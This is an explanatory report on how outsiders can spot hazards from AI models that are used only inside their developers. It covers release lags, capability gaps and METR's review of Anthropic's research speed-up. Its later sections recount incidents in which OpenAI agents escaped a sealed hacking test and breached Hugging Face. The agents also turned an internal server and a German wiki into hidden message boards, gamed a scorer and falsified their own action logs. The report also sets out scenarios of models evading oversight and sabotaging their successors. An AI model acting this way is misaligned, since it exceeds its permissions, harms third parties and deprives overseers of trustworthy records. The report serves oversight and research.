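# How outsiders can detect AI hazards when the most capable models are used only inside the companies that build them

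## What do horizon scanners watch, and what do they lose when a model stays internal?

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of hazards that are not yet established, to allow time to prepare. British civil servants use a definition from the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, which describes it as a methodical examination of information for threats and opportunities beyond the current parliamentary term. Scanners look for weak signals, which are observations that seem like background noise or curiosities until someone connects them with other information and sees a pattern. Spotting these patterns is hard even when information is plentiful. The OECD working paper *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 scanning exercises from 2020 to 2025 and lists interpreting early signals among the remaining difficulties.

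Information about AI hazards has come mostly from released products. A company released a model, other people used it, and everyone else learned from their findings what to worry about. This works less well for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. These now often do real work inside the company that built them for weeks or months before anyone outside can try them, and some may never be released.

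### Who scans for AI hazards

An outside scanner is any body that looks for emerging AI hazards without working for an AI developer. Some are government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models directly. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute evaluated more than 30 leading models in the two years to December 2025, and until then had shared the results mainly within government and with the companies. So a government scanner may know a good deal that never reaches the public.

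Research groups without inside access work from what users post. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched the social network X for screenshots and shared links of conversations in which an AI system seemed to be scheming (covertly pursuing a goal its users or developers did not intend). From 183,420 transcripts, they identified 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, counting only those that scored at least 5 out of 9 for strength of evidence. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. The researchers do not conclude that models became more inclined to scheme. People were also giving AI agents more work, and may have become more willing to post about what went wrong.

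Other scanners repeat counts of this kind. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, relays a count of more than 300 cases in July 2026 in which AI systems escaped users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully. That was nearly double June's figure.

Other analysts try to turn scattered reports into a warning level. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method from intelligence agencies to track loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. The method separates an indicator, a behaviour that would in theory point to the danger (such as resisting shutdown), from an indication, documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The paper's scale starts at level 0, where there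 are no indications. At level 1 indications appear only in research, at level 2 isolated incidents occur in real use, and at level 5, the highest, control has failed and corrective measures do not work. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank behind the scale, places three recent incidents at level 2. Outsiders can change the level only in response to reported incidents, so an incident that stays inside a company does not affect it.

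International reports are further removed from the source data. More than 100 experts contributed to the synthesis in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Such broad participation does not make up for missing data. CADE's summary of the report, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, notes that developers often keep key information proprietary.

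Journalists sometimes learn things that other horizon scanners cannot, because employees talk to them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 press inquiry in which an employee of the AI developer Anthropic said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The public therefore learned of Anthropic's model at least seven months after the company had it, and only because an employee chose to mention it.

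### The signals a release creates

A public signal is any evidence of a model's abilities or behaviour that people outside the company can observe. Releasing a model produces several kinds at once, because many outsiders start working with it for their own reasons.

| Public signal | What outsiders learn from it | What is left while the model stays internal |
|---|---|---|
| Independent benchmark scores | Performance on standard tests that the developer did not run | Nothing, since independent testers have no access |
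| User reports | Strange or harmful behaviour in ordinary work | Nothing from the public; employees are the only users |
| Outside safety tests | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Only tests by evaluators whom the developer admits |
| Misuse cases | What criminals and others actually do with the model | Nothing from the public; misuse by insiders may leave no outside trace |
| Press scrutiny | Failures, disputes and gaps in the company's account | Leaks and interviews |
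| System card (the developer's published account of a model's tests, abilities and safeguards) | What the developer found and what it did about it | Usually nothing until release |

Safety tests check for risks that somebody thought of in advance. The AI Security Institute, for example, published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. User reports are messier, but they cover situations no tester planned for, and they can push a company to fix a problem. When users on X reported that a Replit coding agent had misbehaved, the attention led the company to update the agent, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues.

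Outsiders can also check these signals against one another. They can compare a system card, which is the developer's own account, with independent scores and with what users encounter. When a model stays internal, they lose the scores and the user reports, so they have nothing to compare the card with, if there is one.

### What internal deployment removes

Stix and colleagues, writing for the evaluation group Apollo Research in April 2025, define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". The definition covers models the company later sells as well as those it never releases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that an internally deployed system is operational, doing tasks and producing value, which excludes models still under construction. Stix and colleagues quote the first International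 AI Safety Report, from January 2025: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments."

Kwon and Casper list four ways outsiders can learn about a system on the market without relying on the company's goodwill: user reports, researchers' analysis, media coverage and competitors' scrutiny. For an internal system, they find "no such signals". Outsiders learn only what the company decides to disclose. Kwon and Casper are mainly concerned with how this affects regulation, but the comparison applies equally to newsrooms and research groups.

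"No such signals" is a little too strong, because employees talk, companies invite some testers in, and internal failures occasionally break something that outsiders depend on. Shaffer Shane and colleagues include one such case, in which an AI coding tool used inside Amazon Web Services deleted and rebuilt a software environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Full details are still not public. An outage is a poor early sign, though, because outsiders notice it only after the damage has begun. The same researchers concede that nobody can establish the true rate of scheming in released models without the developers' internal monitoring data, even though those models have users who can post about them.

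The system that employees use may also differ from the one that customers eventually get, even when both run on the same underlying model. Kwon and Casper describe internal research that uses "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Internal systems may also have permissions that no customer's chatbot has: to read a company's private code, write to experimental code, launch training runs or call on other AI systems. Employees may be able to rewrite the standing instructions that govern the model's behaviour. And an internal system can change continuously, because no customers need a stable version, which leaves scanners without fixed versions to compare.

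A system card published at release can describe the product accurately but reveal little about what the company ran internally in the months before. Outside testing has the same weakness. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally.

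### How an unreleased model can cause harm

All this matters more because a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still on the developer's own computers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made this case in January 2025. Much safety practice had assumed that a model was close to harmless until release. METR, an evaluation group, argued that testing before release makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices because their main risk falls on users. It compared powerful AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security begins long before deployment.

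Theft is the simplest route. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Safety testing before release does little to prevent this. METR adds that the risk is hard to reverse, because the weights remain worth stealing for as long as the company holds them, even if it withdraws the product or stops using the model internally. Unreleased models may also be the better target. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that a rival who waits for a release before stealing the model stays months behind, so a thief who wants to catch up has to steal the internal one. The threat has some precedent. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models.

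An employee with access to a helpful-only model can misuse it without stealing it, by asking for things that the public version would refuse. Stix and colleagues mention a slower variant, in which a rogue employee subtly alters training data so that a hidden loyalty persists from one generation of models to the next. However, they discuss theft and insider misuse only in footnotes, and their main argument focuses on two larger scenarios.

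One hazard scanners watch for is the concentration of power. Suppose a company's AI systems become good enough to speed up AI research itself, and each improved system speeds it up further. The company, or a small group within it, could gain abilities in persuasion, intelligence analysis and cyberattack that rival those of a state. A coup normally needs many human conspirators, any of whom may refuse or talk, but AI systems could take their place. Scanners might miss this feedback loop because it could run largely on better software, with little of the chip buying or data centre construction that outsiders have been able to track. Apollo Research concludes that an internal intelligence explosion "may not produce any externally visible warning shots".

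In the other scenario, a misaligned model, one whose goals depart from what its developers intended, helps build its own successors. The Apollo report describes a company that gives such a system the broad task of improving AI research. The system delivers real savings, so the staff grant it more computing power and autonomy. Reviews and human objections slow it down, and it gets more done when it works around them, which training then rewards. Over many rounds it learns to evade oversight routinely. By then it is writing the code and running the experiments that shape the next model, so it could alter the training process, weaken the monitoring or sabotage safety research that might expose it. By the time anybody notices, the misalignment may have passed into systems that the company relies on throughout its operations.

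Stix and colleagues assume that algorithms ordinarily improve threefold a year, so that the same performance needs a third of the computing power twelve months later. If AI assistance raised the rate to ninefold a year, an ordinary year's progress would take six months, since 9^0.5 = 3. These figures are hypothetical. At the faster rate, the same release lag (the time between a model's wide use inside its company and its public release) would hide twice as much progress from horizon scanners.

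The evidence bearing on the last two scenarios has changed since April 2025, when Apollo wrote that full automation of AI research was not yet feasible and that the scheming researchers had seen was incompetent and confined to controlled settings. In January 2026 Kwon and Casper cited Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. By March, Shaffer Shane and colleagues had found scheming-related behaviour in ordinary use, though it was mostly minor and often hard to tell from plain malfunction. In October the British government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were emerging earlier, "during AI development itself". This evidence does not establish that a model has corrupted its successor, but it does mean that the working conditions that scenario requires are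 now largely in place.

An internal period also gives developers time to test and repair a model. AI Frontiers suggests that security firms could use the new model during those months to fix software flaws before attackers get anything comparable. METR grants that secrecy provides a little protection against thieves, but objects that companies impose a risk on people who do not know about it and so cannot prepare. In METR's example, people who know that a model can produce photorealistic images of any scene will distrust such images, while people who do not know can be fooled by whoever has access to the model.

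### Warning time

A small timing model shows what the missing signals cost. It is an illustration with invented dates, not a result from the literature. Define warning time as the interval from the first public signal to the harm:

warning time = date of harm − date of first public signal

Suppose a company puts a model into wide internal use on 1 March, then announces and releases it on 12 April, with no leaks in between. If internal use causes a harm on 20 March, the warning time is −23 days, because the harm comes 23 days before outsiders have any sign that the model exists. A harm that needs public access, such as fraud by a customer, cannot happen before release. If it happens on 30 April, scanners have had 18 days' warning.

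The release lag in this example is 42 days, so in the worst case, a harm on the first day of internal use, the first public signal would come 42 days after the harm. If the company never releases the model, the delay has no such limit, and the first public signal may be the harm itself or a disclosure long afterwards. Even with the same release date, a short notice on 5 March describing the model's abilities and its internal use would have given outsiders 15 days' warning before the harm on 20 March.

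The formula can overstate how much warning the announcement gave. If someone stole the model on 20 March and used it in an attack on 20 May, the warning time counted from 12 April would be 38 days. But the announcement told outsiders only that the model existed, so they had no reason to suspect a theft. Warning time should be counted from the first signal of the hazard, which may come well after the first signal of the model. The same applies when a model has tampered with its successor, because outsiders could test the released model for weeks before they heard of the newer, dangerous one.

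## How far ahead of public models are internal ones?

One measure of internal models' lead is the release lag. Another is the capability gap, the difference in measured ability between the best internal model and the best public model on the same date. Companies rarely publish the dates and scores that outsiders would need to calculate either. But a few lags are known, and in November 2026 an outside team published internal scores from Anthropic that allow a rough estimate of the gap.

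### Known release lags

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case. Most of the company's employees could use an early version by late February 2026, at least six weeks before Anthropic announced the model in April. The general public waited longer. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) treats Claude Fable as the public counterpart of Mythos. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates the release of Claude Fable 5 to 9 June. If Fable 5 counts as the public version of Mythos, general release came about fifteen weeks after most employees had access.

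OpenAI has waited months to release models in the past. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 and released it almost four months later.

| Model | Earlier date | Public date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished, August 2022 | Release, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
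| o3 | Public preview, 20 December 2024 | Release, 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Most staff had an early version, late February 2026 | Announcement, April 2026 | At least 6 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | Most staff had an early Mythos, late February 2026 | Release, 9 June 2026 | About 15 weeks |

These intervals start from different events, so they don't amount to a trend. The GPT-4 figure is an upper bound on the release lag, because staff cannot have used the finished model before training ended. The o3 figure leaves out whatever time OpenAI had the model before the preview. It also describes a milder problem, since outsiders knew throughout those 117 days that o3 existed. Only the Mythos dates start from wide internal use, the event that matters for hazards inside a company. Wide internal use also matters for productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts how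 much code the company's engineers produce and marks the internal arrival of Mythos Preview separately from its release.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Dates alone cannot show how much better the hidden models were. The main source on this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change came from AI itself.

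METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

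METR dated each internal model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so models the company never released appear on the same chart as the ones it sold. These dates are conservative because a small research team may have had a model well before most of the company did.

METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so the scores are Anthropic's own measurements. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work.

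### The capability index

Benchmarks wear out. Once the best models score close to 100% on a test, it no longer separates them, and a model from 2023 may have no useful test in common with one from 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by fitting a single scale to the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then:

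expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and a more capable model should score higher. Many models share some tests with older models and others with newer ones, so the fit can link models that never took the same test. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5, released nearly fourteen months later, at 150.

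METR used Anthropic's own version, the AECI, which includes benchmarks unavailable to outsiders. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's scores, raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more towards its internal tests, which would inflate its figures compared with Epoch's independent ones. Points on the two scales are therefore only roughly comparable. METR also warns that models score near the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes the newest scores the least certain.

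### Twice the earlier pace

METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include in the fit. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. The estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

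Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling, and METR does not settle which is right.

METR's overall judgement drew on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It is uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

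The cause of the acceleration matters because, if AI is driving it, better models could speed up progress further. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors played a large part in late 2025. One researcher described trying many more ideas now that each no longer takes a day or two to program, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate is right, models could be improving only twice as fast, because experiments still have to wait for training runs and many of them fail.

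### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. The findings did depend on it, and METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quotes the company's explanation that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

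A table in the report lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take that finding on trust because the report omits the analysis of bottlenecks. The interviews are also partly redacted, and one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation for the data appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

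Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help competitors go faster. That may well be true, since a method for speeding up AI research is useful to anyone doing it. But the redactions still leave the public relying on METR's judgement, which METR regrets. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose future access by criticising redactions.

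Other evidence persuaded METR more than the index, which is the part of the case that outsiders can examine. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. The redactions make this impossible to confirm. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, which gives the inference some support.

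### What the public models suggest on their own

Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 show that the best public scores across all developers had risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. Fable 5 scored 162.5, within a point of the line. By mid-August, when METR was just starting work at Anthropic, the line had reached 164.5 and Fable 5 was still the best public model in the data. The two-point shortfall is well within the normal scatter, but an outsider looking for an acceleration in the released models alone would have seen, if anything, a slight pause.

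The methods in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* could not have corrected for this. The paper tests for changes of pace in four ways, such as counting only models that set a record on release or carrying the best available score forward day by day. All four depend on when each model became public, so a model in internal use does not affect the results until its release.

Outsiders would have noticed more by looking at Anthropic separately. In a response to METR, now part of the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) objects that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 is visible in the ordinary Epoch index, without data from internal models. Epoch's table supports this. Anthropic's best public score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 by the release of Fable 5, or about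 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast.

But nearly all of that increase depends on Fable 5. If the calculation stops twelve days earlier, at Claude Opus 4.8, the later pace is about 16 points a year and the ratio drops to 1.3. No Anthropic model in Epoch's data beat Fable 5 over the rest of the summer. The public record was therefore consistent with a single jump, when Anthropic introduced a new class of model, followed by progress at the old rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* likewise considered that the pace might fall back after Mythos Preview if that model owed its scores to an unusually large amount of computing power.

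Anthropic's internal models make it hard to explain the acceleration as a single jump. After a single jump, later models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point, but Anthropic's newer unreleased models improved faster than that. Mowshowitz, who had doubted the single-jump explanation but considered it a valid reading of the public models, concludes that it no longer works. Including the additional internal models raised the estimated acceleration only slightly, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9.

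The new points do not rule out a jump altogether. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redraws METR's chart in several ways and finds that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well, but notes that the error bars are very large. And nostalgebraist questions the cause of the faster pace. OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later, in which case its pace need not keep rising.

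Even with these doubts, this is the clearest measured case in which public data misled outsiders. The data showed that Anthropic had sped up, but not that the faster pace had continued over the summer or how far the company's best models had moved ahead. According to Mowshowitz, even METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The companies' own statements were a better guide than the public trend. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

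### Brinton's estimate of the gap

METR's chart also allows a direct estimate of the capability gap. In *If it's not safe for the public*, a LessWrong post of 24 November 2026, Jacob Brinton compared internal and public capability for each day from late February, when most staff got the early version of Mythos Preview, to late September, when most got a model METR calls Model 4. The average gap was about 5 AECI points, or 5.4 after allowing for a period in which Anthropic had rolled Fable back. Another variant of the calculation gives 4.5.

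Five points on Epoch's version of the index is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which was released four months later. The LessWrong user dprkay reads the recent AECI trend as about 29 points a year, and dividing that by METR's factor of 1.9 gives roughly 15 points a year for the earlier period. Five points is then about nine weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace, or four months at its earlier pace.

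The gap varies a lot around the average. Two of the internal models in the chart have the same dates as public ones and are only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. The gap was presumably widest in the weeks before a major release and narrowest just after.

Brinton's figure is uncertain because it rests on a handful of internal models and METR's chart has large error bars. A more serious weakness is that the chart covers only Anthropic. A scanner can test any company's released models, and for part of this period OpenAI's were well ahead of Anthropic's. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in late April, when Anthropic's best generally available model, Claude Opus 4.7, was at 155.9. Anthropic's lead in those weeks would have been much smaller if measured against the best public model from any developer. But the calculation also leaves out the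 models that OpenAI, Google and others were using internally, any of which may have been further ahead. The 5 points measure how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of those its customers could use, during seven months that began with an exceptionally good model, so they are a poor guide to the industry as a whole.

### Why a faster pace widens the gap

The lag and the gap are connected. If the public eventually gets what staff already have, then:

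capability gap ≈ pace of progress × release lag

A six-week lag produces a gap of 1.7 points at a rate of 15 points a year, and 3.3 points at 29 points a year. A fifteen-week lag, like the one between early Mythos and Fable 5, produces gaps of 4.3 and 8.4 points at those rates. Brinton's 5-point gap corresponds to an effective lag of nine weeks at the faster rate.

To keep the gap constant when the pace doubles, a company would have to release each model in half the time.

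The formula works best when progress is smooth. A new class of model can open a gap of several points on the day staff first use it, whatever the average pace. Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to the index. A small rise may enable a model to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, while a large rise elsewhere on the scale may create no new hazard.

### Will the gap keep growing?

In December 2026, Patel expected the gap to grow, partly because of the arithmetic above. Patel also expected the lag itself to lengthen, because the leading company would have more to lose and less to gain from releasing a model.

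Releasing a model takes a lot of work that using it internally does not. The company has to build filters against misuse, design products, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model in skills that its own researchers hardly need, such as making slides or animated videos. This work takes staff and time away from building the next model. Patel also foresees political risks. If each release visibly threatens the jobs of another group of office workers, companies may fear that governments will step in, whereas internal AI research attracts less attention. Some people already consider the best internal models too dangerous to release, and Axios reported this fear among employees in November.

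Patel argues that a company which expects to reach superintelligence first will value getting there first far more than extra sales of its current models. Patel therefore proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days.

Money is the strongest pressure on companies to release their models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts revenue growth at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold rate in 2026. Revenue pays for the computing power that companies need for the research Patel thinks will crowd out releases. Anthropic also had investors to consider. When METR's report came out, the company was preparing what might be the largest stock-market flotation ever, according to Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated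 Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Competition gives companies a reason to release models quickly. Between mid-November 2025 and early June 2026, six models from three companies set new public records in Epoch's data. Slower developers are close behind. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed the record score that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had set in February. A company that kept a model off the market for five months could find a competitor already selling something similar, perhaps for less.

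These pressures limit the gap less than they seem to, because a company can stay competitive by selling any model that is better than its rivals' models. A developer with a large internal lead could release older or weaker models, keep its customers and revenue, and reserve its strongest model for research. It would have to release a stronger one if rivals' public models caught up with its own, but its faster internal progress makes that less likely. Rivals can also improve their models by training on a released model's outputs, which gives the leader another reason to hold its best one back.

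The evidence for Patel's forecast is therefore stronger on pace than on lag. METR's data support a faster pace at Anthropic, though how much faster, and for how long, is very uncertain. No comparable data show the lag lengthening. The few dated cases measure different things, and the longest lag among them is GPT-4's, from 2022 and 2023. But the capability gap can widen even if the lag stays the same. If the pace doubled again, a company that still took fifteen weeks to release a model would be almost 17 points ahead of the public, more than the whole industry's public progress in a year on Epoch's trend.

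## Which hazards from unreleased models have outsiders discovered, and how late?

In the summer of 2026, outsiders found two large incidents caused by OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that work through tasks on their own with tools such as web browsers. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Agents had also taken over a neglected German wiki in May and June, but nobody outside OpenAI connected the takeover with the company until late August. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July, while testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Enough dates are known for all three incidents to work out who noticed first, who already knew and how long the public waited.

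### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an AI-led attack, but it did not know whose system was responsible. In its notice, quoted by Scientific American, the company described many thousands of actions by an autonomous system and said the model behind them was "still not known".

OpenAI did not know either when its staff contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer checking whether the breach had exposed OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI went public the next day. It blamed two of its most capable models, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. On 28 July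 it added that the agents had also compromised accounts on other companies' platforms, as House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) noted in a letter to the company.

OpenAI published the fullest account on 26 August, in a technical report. The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability inside an environment that OpenAI intended to seal off from the internet. They got out on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. A research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent did most of this. Only a small number of staff used the prototype, and OpenAI never intended to release it. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale to customers, but it had reduced safeguards during the test.

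A prototype like this would have no date on a chart like METR's, because most of OpenAI's employees never used it. It was also no larger than GPT-5.6 Sol. A scanner who watched only the largest models in wide internal use would have missed it.

### What OpenAI had seen before July

OpenAI had several earlier signs. On 12 May an agent used an internal server, which OpenAI provided for installing software, to leave a note asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had also used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time an internal team saw both the message board and the internet access.

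The next sign was a security alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and decided they did not need to stop it. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the server offline, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders shut the server down, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and told the software's maker, JFrog, on 6 July. Tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board.

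OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. If made public, they could also have warned outsiders. The first public signal came on 16 July, five days after the intrusion began, so the warning time was −5 days. A public notice would have given 46 days' warning if issued on 26 May, 14 days if issued on 27 June, and 6 days if issued on 5 July.

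Those figures are generous, because a notice in June would probably have described a misbehaving test on OpenAI's own servers and not mentioned Hugging Face. But every company that hosts AI benchmarks would have learned from it that agents were leaving their test environments to look for help. Hugging Face could then have checked for exposed user logins, which the agents later exploited. On 5 August, OpenAI researchers spoke publicly about the server takeover for the first time, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). That was 40 days after the takeover began.

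### METR's investigation

Two METR employees and a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), changed the public account.

METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, out of about 1,200 that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible.

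METR also concluded that the agents' main motive was to find out how the automated scorer worked. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's, had said they were stealing the answers to a test. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and the agents given those tasks looked for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. They had worked out the answers early on, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got them. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fake a legitimate solution. They learned to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Anyone who investigates such an incident from a company's logs therefore has to consider that the agents may have altered them.

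OpenAI allowed METR to investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts METR reviewed came from 7 July or later, which may explain why the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, complained that OpenAI had allowed data on only a single week. The investigation did not cover the activity in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

The investigation was more substantial than Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, suggested when he dismissed it as six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators". OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the team back twice and supplied more data when METR pointed out gaps. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR states that, apart from the cases it flags, nothing important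 to its conclusions was missing. METR was in a much worse position in its later assessment of Anthropic. However, the OpenAI investigation covered only one fortnight, so it missed an incident that happened outside that period.

### The German wiki

DseWiki, a German site for programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May. They were working on timed research tasks and were allowed to read the web but not write to it. They found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to swap answers and tips for getting round their restrictions.

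*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the rest of the timeline. On 2 June a human moderator noticed the posts and deleted them as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They responded to the moderator's deletion of pages in alphabetical order by making backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

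The moderator was therefore the first outsider to see the hazard, nine days after it reached the site and 94 days before the public heard of it. But it was a weak signal, because a flood of strange links on an old wiki looks like spam, and nobody yet had a reason to investigate further.

The Hugging Face attack was that reason. Afterwards, a group including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, searched the open web for stray AI agents. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to suggest kinds of site where agents might be able to leave messages, and in late August they found DseWiki. Reuters published the story on 4 September as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter).

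At that point, the evidence linking the incident to OpenAI was circumstantial but strong. About half of the agents had chosen names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day.

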